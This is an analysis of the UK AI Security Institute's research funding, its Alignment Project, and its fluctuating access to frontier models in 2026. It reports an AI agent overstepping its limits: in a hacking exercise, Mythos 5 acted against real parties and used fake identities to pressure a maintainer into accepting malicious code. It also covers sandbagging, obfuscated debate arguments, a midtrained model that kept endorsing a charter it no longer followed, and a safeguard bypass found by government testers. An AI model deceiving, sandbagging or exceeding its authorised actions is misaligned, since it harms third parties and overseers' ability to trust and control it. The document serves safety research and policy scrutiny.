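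Drug companies are a poor guide to how much AI developers can gain from public research. A drug company reads public research on leukaemia because it can patent and sell a medicine, whereas a frontier developer earns little from a better way to investigate accidents in hospitals. AISI's grants are therefore most likely to encourage or displace private research at smaller companies that help others use AI. One such company, Newton's Tree, won a grant to study the oversight of language models in clinics, and might well have done some of that work commercially. AISI's money probably made more difference to a university project on AI incidents, which had no obvious commercial backer.

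### From hospitals and courts to frontier developers

No frontier developer received a systemic grant, and most of the projects concern people who buy AI or regulate its use. The projects are most likely to help hospitals supervise their software better or help regulators learn which questions to ask. This would affect developers only if it changed what their customers demanded or what the law required.

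The CETaS report went further and recommended changes to AI companies' products. It recommended that chatbots warn users who ask about an event that is still unfolding, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, set up new channels for sharing intelligence about threats. For the government, it recommended a crisis plan with agreed thresholds for action and formal arrangements for sharing data with the companies. It also recommended that Ofcom examine the money behind AI-generated falsehoods in its consultation on fraudulent advertising.

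A developer can ignore the request for a warning, just as it can ignore AISI, and no developer seems to have publicly credited the report with a change to its chatbot. A developer might still add a warning, because a short message is easy to add and Grok's mistakes were embarrassing. The request to Ofcom has more force because Ofcom can impose duties on the platforms it regulates. If Ofcom ever did so in response, AISI's £200,000 would have helped make the case for duties that AISI has no power to impose itself.

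AISI can fairly reply that the programme was never meant to change developers' conduct. Its stated aim was to safeguard "societal systems" as AI advances and spreads, and AISI presented the work as a complement to its tests of models. If those tests show that a model can help with cyber-attacks, systemic research examines how vulnerable the power grid is to such attacks and how to protect it. This protection would work equally well against a model whose developer had never cooperated with AISI, including one that a foreign company had released for anyone to download.

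Better defences could make it easier for a developer to leave a fault in place and argue that hospitals and power companies should protect themselves, but leaving them unprepared for models that AISI has no power to stop seems clearly worse. The programme's more serious weakness is that it has funded so little preparation. Twenty one-year projects could identify some of the dangers and suggest remedies, but testing those remedies in working hospitals or telephone networks would have required the larger grants that AISI had planned.

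## Pooled research funding: the Alignment Project

Unlike most of the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the Alignment Project funds research on AI models themselves, and AISI pays only part of the cost. It is a *pooled fund*, in which one body sets the research agenda and selects the projects while several others contribute money or computing. A charity that wants to support alignment research but has no staff who can judge a proof in complexity theory can rely on AISI's reviewers, and a researcher can reach sixteen backers with one application.

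### One competition with several payers

The government launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and companies with commercial ideas could attract venture capital. The smallest grants were £50,000. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which let universities rent machines they could not afford to buy.

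The first backers included AWS, Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, several charities and investors, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and more charities and investors joined, and the total rose to £27 million. Two frontier developers therefore help pay for a fund run by the institute that tests their models, which raises a question about the institute's independence.

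The Alignment Project's backers share a competition but largely fund projects separately. A Canadian research programme run by the charity CIFAR paid for four Canadian researchers, two of them from Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta. The British government directly funded a team at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany, where five researchers will spend two years studying whether models can tell when somebody is testing them. Investors may also fund companies that apply, in return for a stake in the business.

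AISI still runs most of the selection. Its staff read short expressions of interest. As in the Challenge Fund, each shortlisted team then spends about three weeks revising its proposal with a member of staff, here called a "research sponsor". UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the sponsor then withdraws so that an independent panel can judge the full application without hearing from its advocate. A proposal must pass on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. Some funders may also apply their own scoring, so AISI does not fully control where the partners' money goes.

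A seven-member advisory board guides the fund. It includes Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, who have both won the Turing Award for computing, and Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Zico Kolter, another member, also sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

AISI normally pays grantees monthly, after they have done the work and reported on it. As with the systemic grants, grantees own what they invent, but the fund also gets a free worldwide licence that it can extend to others. AISI could use this licence to pass a method to a developer even if the grantee wanted to charge for it. But the licence is non-exclusive, so AISI could not stop the grantee from giving the same method to a developer that refused to let AISI test its models.

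The venture capital strand might produce something that can be withheld, because a start-up can keep its software private and charge for it. The start-up, and perhaps its investors, could then refuse customers. AISI could do so only if the deal included that right.

### The first round

Applications closed on 10 September 2025, six weeks after they opened. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and, on 20 February 2026, announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries.

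About 7.5% of applicants succeeded, much the same as for the systemic grants. Most of the selection happened early. Only one application in eight reached the shortlist, and nearly six in ten of those won funding. AISI's timetable allowed its staff a week to sift the expressions of interest. If they kept to it, they must have rejected about 700 proposals after a fairly quick reading.

The £27 million is an average of £450,000 per project, more than twice the largest systemic grant. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, enough for a dozen average projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company had no influence on the selection, and that its money let the fund support more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved.

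In February, AISI and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* both described £27 million as available for alignment research. By August, AISI stated on the fund's homepage that the first round had awarded more than £27 million. Both statements would be true if the backers had pledged the money by February and then committed all of it to the first round. OpenAI's account supports this, because its contribution was for proposals already in that round, and there has been no later round. The total may include computing credits and investments as well as cash, though, so the average cash grant could be well below £450,000.

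AISI had planned a second round. The government promised in February that it would open in the summer, and a March version of UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated this. By August, the homepage said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, and by early December there was no sign of one. AISI does not seem to have explained why.

Dropping the round wasted some work, because AISI's specialists had spent weeks improving 41 shortlisted proposals that did not win. AISI had also told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their ideas and try again but, as with the systemic grants, then gave them no date for doing so.

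### A research agenda for people in other fields

Many alignment researchers come from machine learning, and AISI wanted people from other fields. AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* therefore divides alignment into eleven areas, most of them named after an academic discipline or technical speciality, so that an economist or a psychologist can easily find problems they know how to work on. The areas include cryptography, probability, cognitive science and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The agenda also covers AI control, which looks for ways to prevent a model from causing harm even if it is trying to.

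The agenda starts from a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's alignment team sketches such an argument for a proposed training method and looks for steps that nobody can yet justify. It then tries to turn each gap into a problem that an expert can solve without understanding the whole argument. The team thought there were already enough of these problems to occupy ten times as many theorists as were working on alignment.

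One example is debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Suppose an AI claims that a 10,000-line program has no hidden flaw. A person can't check every line, so a second AI tries to refute the claim by pointing to a particular line, and the person judges only that dispute. Developers would reward whichever AI won. Researchers hope this would make honesty the best strategy, because a false claim would always have a weak point that the opponent could expose.

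A dishonest AI may be able to hide the weak point in its argument, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments. The time the dishonest side needs to build an argument grows fairly slowly with the argument's length, while the time the honest side needs to find the flaw may grow exponentially. If an argument with *n* parts took *n*² steps to build and 2ⁿ steps to refute, one with 50 parts would take 2,500 steps to build and about a million billion to refute. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for improved forms of debate that avoid this problem, and for proofs of how much computing they would need.

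Even a debate that nearly always produced the right answer might not be safe. If training left a model with an error rate of one in 10,000, it would be wrong about 100 times in a million answers. If the errors were random, most would probably do little harm, but a model that could choose its errors might make them on the answers that mattered most. The usual theory of machine learning treats errors as random, so the alignment team wants theory that also covers models that choose their errors.

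Another problem on the agenda is whether pieces of evidence are independent. If three independent checks each miss a flaw 10% of the time, all three will miss it only once in a thousand cases (0.1³). If they share the same blind spot, all three will miss it once in ten cases, and the second and third checks add nothing. An AI trying to persuade its supervisor could offer a lot of evidence that looked independent but wasn't.

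One question in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* builds on a proof that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do should sometimes pay the worker a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that the worker can't do anything disastrous, such as sabotage. Nobody can safely assume this about a powerful AI, so AISI asks what the best contract would be without that assumption. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* deals with why a model that does well in training may behave differently elsewhere, and UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* seeks tests for work that people lack the time or expertise to check.

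When it published the agenda, AISI said it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". It also acknowledged that some areas, especially debate, were more detailed because its staff and collaborators had worked on them. The agenda therefore reflects both AISI's view of what the field neglects and its researchers' interests.

### Three projects and their results

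AISI chose three of the 60 projects to show the range of the work. The clearest result so far comes from the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. In its agenda, AISI had cited their earlier research and asked whether it could help with alignment, so their project is good evidence that the agenda reached the outsiders it was written for.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to set rules for an AI when its user knows neither its preferences nor its capabilities. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules, such as those of an auction, that lead people with private information to act as the designer hopes. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the right action is a number *θ*, which the AI knows and the human doesn't. If the AI takes action *a*, the human's payoff is −(*a* − *θ*)². The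 AI's payoff is −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias, so without any rules it will choose *θ* + *b*.

Suppose *b* is 2. When the right action is 10, the AI chooses 12, and the human loses 4. If the human forbids any action above 11, the loss falls to 1. But when the right action is 15, the same limit forces the AI to stop at 11, and the loss is 16 instead of 4. Restrictions therefore protect the human from a biased AI but also prevent some useful actions, so the human would like to know how biased and how capable the AI is before setting them.

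Testing can provide that information only in some cases. A model can *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. If more capable models are also less biased, the human can promise more freedom to models that pass harder tests. The more capable models then benefit from showing what they can do, the weaker and more biased ones can't copy them, and the human does as well as if there had been no uncertainty. If more capable models are more biased, a model that revealed its ability would face tighter limits, so it would sandbag. Testing is then useless, and the best the human can do is set the same limits for every model.

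This matters for AISI because developers already use test results to decide how to release a model, and AISI supplies some of those results. Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately simplified, and they assume that an AI has stable preferences and pursues them consistently. Their paper, which is a preliminary draft, gives developers a reason to worry about sandbagging and some idea of when to worry most, but no ready-to-use test.

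LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, won a grant for Scientist AI, a system that would predict what is true without having goals of its own. Bengio also advises the fund, but AISI told applicants it would consider conflicts of interest, and a separate panel judged the proposals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory. The system would first label its training data to distinguish facts from claims. If a web page said "this medicine is safe", the system would record that somebody had made that claim at a certain time and place, without treating it as a fact.

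The system would then learn to estimate how likely a statement is, given all this evidence. Its training would never reward a prediction for what happened after somebody acted on it, so it would have no direct reason to learn to influence people. A guardrail would use the same predictor to decide whether to release an answer. With *p*₁ as the probability of harm if the system answers and *p*₀ as the probability if it stays silent, it would withhold the answer when:

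log[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − log[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] > *α*

For example, if answering raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left side would be about 2.3, so a system with *α* set to 1 would not answer.

Bengio and colleagues proved that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, provided that such predictors are rare among all possible ones and that training does not push towards them. They argue that to cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Both assumptions are debatable. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse of the system, and the paper specifies what the labelling must achieve but doesn't supply a finished method.

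The Alignment Project's contribution to this is hard to judge. Bengio had proposed Scientist AI in 2025, and AISI's original agenda cited the idea, so the research was under way before the award. The grant may have sped it up or paid for parts that have not yet appeared.

The third project concerns optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training to reduce its errors. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible models they will get. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing an optimiser whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training towards the kind of model they want. They will also test a change to the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for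 Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), a paper on that change, came out before the award and credits other funders. The grant does not seem to have led to a published result yet.

### Whether developers have used the research

No frontier developer seems to have publicly adopted a result from the Alignment Project. The funded research closest to current practice is an experiment on *alignment midtraining*, a technique on which both OpenAI and Anthropic have published research. After a model's initial training, developers train it on many documents about how it should behave before teaching it to act as an assistant. They hope it will learn general principles and apply them in situations that nobody demonstrated.

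Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, with money from the Alignment Project and the American funder Coefficient Giving. They invented a world in which a model chooses ships for trading voyages. One set of documents taught it to follow a charter of rules, even when this cost more. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the ship required by the charter was also the most profitable, so the examples did not favour either following the charter or seeking profit. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

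The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the right answer was to maximise profit. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. But in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a tester who only asked about its principles would have missed the change.

They also trained a model on all seven of the charter's rules but gave it demonstrations of only five. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter. This is an improvement, but 53% is too low to rely on for a rule against helping to make weapons.

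A developer could act on these findings by searching its training data for small numbers of contradictory examples. But Baines and colleagues cautioned that companies may do midtraining differently and asked them to publish more about their methods. Even when outsiders show that the technique fails in an invented world, only the company can find out whether it fails in the model it is about to release.

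Some ideas may reach developers through personal contact and leave no public trace. Andrew Koh, who wrote the mechanism design paper with Bergemann and Morris, works at both Google DeepMind and Columbia University. Koh can mention a result to a colleague at DeepMind, and it might affect an experiment there without anyone crediting AISI. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot measure it.

The lack of adoption is also only weak evidence that the fund has failed, because the awards are less than ten months old and much of the research is theoretical. In explaining its contribution, OpenAI described outside research as a way to explore ideas that don't fit a company's plans and might matter if today's main methods stop working. By that standard, the fund could still prove useful if developers ignored most of the 60 projects for years and then urgently needed one of them.

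### Irving's $160 million

The Alignment Project was large for its field when it opened with £15 million, then worth about $20 million. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. However, ARIA was already spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI.

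A single private grant has since far exceeded the fund. Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist at the launch, founded a nonprofit called Resolution in June 2026. The following month it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it the organisation's largest grant for technical AI safety.

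| Source of money | Amount | Approximate value in dollars | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's technical alignment grants in the year before the launch | $12 million | $12 million | Several projects |
| Alignment Project, July 2025 | £15 million | $20 million | Not yet chosen |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | £27 million | $36 million | 60 projects |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | $79 million | One research programme |
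| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million | $160 million | One nonprofit |

Resolution's grant is about 4.4 times the size of the Alignment Project's first round, at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs. The base alone is three times what AISI and its partners raised for the first round's 60 projects.

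Resolution also got its money faster. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, while AISI took nearly seven months from opening the fund to announcing its awards. The comparison is a little unfair, because AISI had to compare hundreds of applicants it didn't know and Coefficient was backing one well-known scientist, but it does show that a private funder can commit money while the government is still reviewing applications.

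Resolution is hiring a single team, with pay well above academic levels, and plans to use AI to do part of the theoretical research. AISI spread its money across universities, where researchers also teach and apply for other grants. Resolution argues that academic research is too slow when superintelligent AI could arrive within a few years. If that is right, the best paper from a two-year university grant might appear after developers have made the decisions it was meant to inform. But members of a single team are more likely to share a mistaken assumption, and Resolution currently has only one funder.

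Developers' own spending would be the more important comparison, but no frontier developer seems to publish a reliable figure for alignment research. OpenAI describes its investment as heavy but gives no number. Any figure would also depend on what counted as alignment research, because the same engineer may work on making a model both more obedient and more useful.

### The argument over AISI as a funder

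Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry about staff time, and they also think AISI should concentrate on what only it can do, which in their view rules out becoming a research funder. They propose that it set out a research agenda for one or two neglected subjects in partnership with ARIA, and have its experts advise on what to study.

Their concern about staff time is reasonable. As a rough illustration with invented figures, if staff spent half an hour on each of 800 expressions of interest, two days on each of 101 shortlisted proposals, and half a day a month for a year on each of 60 projects, the total would be about 615 working days, or nearly three people's work for a year. AISI can probably spare three of its hundred or more specialists, but the best person to sponsor a project on deceptive models may also be the one AISI most needs for testing such models.

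Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal resembles the Alignment Project, whose pooled fund already lets AISI choose the problems while others provide some of the money. ARIA is one of the backers. AISI could keep the work that needs its expertise and hand the contracts, payments and routine reports to a partner. It would still need to read the research proposals, because its judgement matters most there.

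The case for a state agenda rests on a coordination problem. Researchers tend to choose questions that are elegant or easy to make progress on, and the alignment team argued that this leaves other questions neglected, even when a whole safety argument depends on them. Companies are tempted to let others pay for a proof that anyone can use. Charities might pay for it, but they depend on a few donors and often fund people they already know. A government institute can publish a list of neglected problems, invite anyone in the world to work on them, and count a result as a success even if it helps every developer equally.

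Resolution's grant weakens this argument. Resolution combines theory with careful experiments, which is similar to much of what AISI wanted to support, and a private funder has now paid far more for this work than the Alignment Project did. Private funders evidently can be persuaded to support such an agenda when someone with Irving's reputation asks. AISI may have helped by giving Irving a place to develop the agenda, but that would be influence through a former employee, over whom it no longer has any authority.

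Coefficient's money is less likely to reach an economist at Yale or a physicist at Stanford who has never worked on alignment. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of its grant but will spend most of it on its own staff and computing. AISI can do the most good by finding outsiders and giving them well-defined problems. This requires its specialists' time and regular funding rounds, but fairly little money. The Alignment Project has had only one round so far.

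## Dependence between the institute and the AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic help fund the Alignment Project and decide whether AISI can test their next models. AISI gives both companies free testing by specialists. Each side depends on the other to the extent that it would be worse off if the other withdrew, even with the best replacement. AISI has more to lose than the companies, and in September 2026 it missed a test of one of Anthropic's most powerful models.

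### What each side would lose

Without AISI, developers would mainly lose expert testing. They describe some of it in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports AISI's tests in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent tries to break into. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a separate section on AISI's tests of the company's cyber safeguards. These mentions also give developers some credibility, since customers may trust a result more if government testers produced it.

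Developers could replace much of what AISI provides. CAISI tests models for the American government, METR and Apollo Research test them independently, and the developers employ their own testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and from American nonprofits.

AISI has no comparable alternative to the access developers give it. If every developer withdrew, its staff could still test models that anyone can download, and they could use ChatGPT or Claude like other customers. But they would lose access to models in the weeks before release, to versions with the safeguards switched off, and to whatever developers tell them about how those safeguards work.

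| Who withdraws | What the other side loses | Best replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Free expert testing | CAISI, nonprofits and the developer's own testers |
| AISI | A government institute's name in the system card | CAISI's name |
| AISI | Future research that AISI would have funded | The developer's own research, or research that charities fund |
| Developers | Models before release | None |
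| Developers | Versions without safeguards | Downloadable models, which are different models |
| Developers | Money for alignment grants | The Treasury or charities |

If only one company withdrew, AISI could continue working with the others, but it would have little to tell ministers about that company's next model before its public release.

### The American government's controls

Until the summer of 2026, AISI and a developer could largely settle early access between themselves. In June the Trump administration blocked foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American officials feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and reach the more powerful hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the officials had found only a narrow weakness, and that the same standard could stop the release of all frontier models.

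Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for a British exemption. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) cited a source who saw "zero chance" of one. American officials thought any relaxation would probably apply to everyone. The administration later restored access, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its science office then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. AISI had spent three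 years making itself useful to developers, who were now no longer the only ones deciding who could use their models.

### The lost test of Mythos 5.1

According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The model has relaxed safeguards, so Anthropic gives it only to approved organisations, for work such as defending computer networks. At launch, Anthropic said that only American organisations could use it for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI did not get to test the model. Jones reported that Anthropic had never before bypassed AISI when releasing a model.

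Anthropic had therefore already left AISI out more than three weeks before anyone reported a request from the White House. It may not have acted alone, since its announcement suggests that the American government was already involved in deciding who could have the model. But Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly whether officials asked it to exclude AISI.

OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that same week, on 3 September, even though OpenAI rated the model's hacking abilities as "critical". De Zoete, AISI's director, mentioned this test when he acknowledged that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. He said AISI kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers", and the Cabinet Office said it was still working closely with Anthropic.

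*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* on private concern in both Whitehall and AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a wider fear in Britain that Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed frontier models.

### The White House's request and its reversal

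On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners. This makes some sense, because if a model can find unknown weaknesses in American networks, the government will want to repair them before more people have the model. But giving a model to a small team of an ally's testers is very different from releasing it. The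 claim about every new model is also hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with Astra.

Reports differ on which models the request affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Kelly counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Stan names only Mythos 5.1 as withheld, as does Koopman (2026) in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*. The three newer models were already on sale when Politico published its story, so AISI could at least use the public versions. AISI may have missed the chance to test them before release, but Mythos 5.1 is the only model it has acknowledged not receiving.

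The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credits the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, the minister for AI. Reuters's only source for the reversal was the *Telegraph*. The Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), notes that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

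| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | The US blocks foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without a test by AISI |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after a test by AISI |
| 22 September | Burnham meets Trump at the United Nations; the companies launch Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request |
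| 9 October | Trump's AI task force says that developers must report security incidents |
| 11 October | The *Telegraph* reports the reversal |

The interruption is usually given as 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. It is unclear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

### AISI's own security incident

A recent security problem at AISI might have made American officials more cautious. On 28 July its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team reviewed 122 runs of one hacking exercise and found that in ten, an agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities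 in UK AISI Test* (2026).

In one run, Mythos 5 invented several online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI accepted some responsibility, saying that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' classifiers, which are programs that detect and block hacking attempts.

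AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, and four weeks later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement. No public evidence seems to connect the two events, though the timing is suggestive. In Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), Reuters mentioned a series of incidents as background to the White House's concerns about cybersecurity. But American companies had incidents too, so the August incident would not obviously have singled AISI out.

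### What AISI's tools and grants could not prevent

AISI supplied Inspect and funded research before, during and after the interruption. Neither prevented the loss of access, and because both barely changed between September and October, they can't by themselves explain why access came back. They may still have helped, for example if somebody in Washington listened to Narayan more readily because AISI's work was good. It's impossible to tell from a single case, because nobody knows how long the interruption would have lasted if AISI had never released Inspect.

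The American government also benefited from AISI's software. CAISI could keep running tests with Inspect's built-in agent throughout the interruption. AISI could have refused to run joint tests or share its experts' time, but there is no sign that it threatened to, and refusing would have deprived it of information it needed.

Comparing the two companies also gives some reason to doubt that the tools gave AISI leverage. Anthropic built Petri, part of its routine safety assessment, on Inspect, and it backed the Alignment Project from the start. There is much less evidence that OpenAI uses Inspect, and it joined the project later. Yet Anthropic withheld a model in early September and OpenAI did not. The comparison covers only one decision by each company, and the models differed. Washington had already restricted foreign access to an earlier Mythos model. Still, it shows that a developer can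 rely on AISI's software regularly and leave AISI out.

A developer may withhold a model from AISI even if it values the institute's tests, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that the tests have a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cost the developer £50 million. They are then worth about £5 million to the company. If sharing the model against the White House's wishes carried even a 5% risk of another export ban, and a ban would cost £500 million, the expected loss would be £25 million, so the company would withhold the model. The tests would have to be worth more than five times as much to justify sharing it. A free tool would not strengthen the case for sharing, because the company could keep using it anyway.

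### Explanations for the reversal

Diplomacy is the explanation with the most direct evidence, but that evidence comes from one newspaper's account, and British ministers had good reason to want the credit. Lobbying had apparently achieved little in June, when Starmer wanted Anthropic's models back for all of Britain. Narayan needed access only for a small team of government testers, which would have been easier for the White House to accept.

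American policy may also have been changing for other reasons. Reuters took the reversal as a sign that the administration was becoming more open to international work on AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, although Trump had often dismissed binding safety requirements.

As worded, the request also set an order of testing rather than a permanent ban. American testers may have caught up on testing the models that worried them. Or the companies may have asked the White House to let AISI back in because they missed its help. That would be the best evidence that AISI's help is valuable, but neither company seems to have said that it made such a request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted.

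### Faults that developers repaired

The best evidence that AISI has changed what developers do comes from its tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding "dozens of vulnerabilities" before release, a claim that comes from the 2025–26 annual report of AISI's former department.

That figure doesn't cover repairs, but the companies have given some examples. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, after tests that covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It said that some reports led to engineering fixes and others to further training of its classifiers. Anthropic said in the same month that British and American government testers had found a general method of getting round its safeguards, and that it had restructured them instead of just blocking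 that method.

This is fairly strong evidence. The companies wanted to look cooperative, and they chose which cases to describe, but a company gains little by inventing weaknesses in its own product. The harder part is to know which repairs would have happened anyway. If AISI finds *N* faults, developers repair a share *r* of them, and they would have found a share *s* of the repaired ones in time without help, then:

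repairs due to AISI = *N* × *r* × (1 − *s*)

To take invented figures, if AISI found 40 faults (*N*), developers repaired three-quarters of them (*r*), and they would have found 60% of the repaired faults themselves (*s*), AISI would deserve credit for 12 repairs. AISI could publish *N* and *r* without revealing how any attack works. Only the developers could estimate *s*, and even they would be guessing.

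Repairs of this kind also disrupt a developer's business far less than delaying a release would. A company doesn't want its chatbot to help with a biological weapon, so AISI is mostly telling it how to do something it already wants to do. This influence is useful and may prevent serious harm, but it gives no reason to think that a developer would accept a highly disruptive recommendation, such as delaying a release by six months.

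After the July incident, Anthropic examined how its model had behaved in AISI's test and published its assessment in October alongside a separate report from AISI. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny, and said that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. A developer would want to know this before releasing such a model, but Anthropic learned it afterwards, and partly because AISI's precautions were too weak.

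### Whether the free goods helped to earn access

AISI learned about these faults because developers gave it access to their models and its staff knew how to attack them. Open tools and research funding could have contributed only indirectly. They did not secure the initial access, because leading developers agreed in principle to government testing in November 2023, six months before AISI released Inspect and long before it made any grants.

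Inspect may have helped AISI to keep that access. A company whose engineers already know the software can more easily understand AISI's results, rerun its tests and check fixes. For example, Anthropic developed Petri and let AISI use an early version when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. But any tool that both sides knew would offer the same convenience, so Inspect probably saved some days of work without determining whether a test took place.

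The effect on recruitment may matter more. Good engineers often like to work on software that people outside their organisation use, and the Alignment Project gives AISI's researchers contact with leading academics. If this helps AISI recruit people who can find faults that a developer's own team missed, its free tools and grants contribute to the service that developers value most. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, for instance by asking recruits why they joined. AISI's access to unreleased models also attracts people, so the causation could run the other way.

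Koopman reported that several of AISI's staff had taken sick leave for stress and received counselling. If the same few specialists also maintain free tools and review grant proposals, the extra work could exhaust them and weaken the expertise that earns AISI its access.

### Company money and the biosecurity laboratory

Losing OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project would have a noticeable effect on AISI, but the government's latest increase in AISI's own funding is more than twenty times as large.

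The companies have promised far more for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in late October 2026, about two weeks after the reported return of AISI's access. The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It will receive £100 million in public money, £100 million from OpenAI and up to £100 million from Anthropic, so the two companies could supply up to two-thirds of the announced total. Google DeepMind and the biotechnology company Basecamp Research will also work with the lab.

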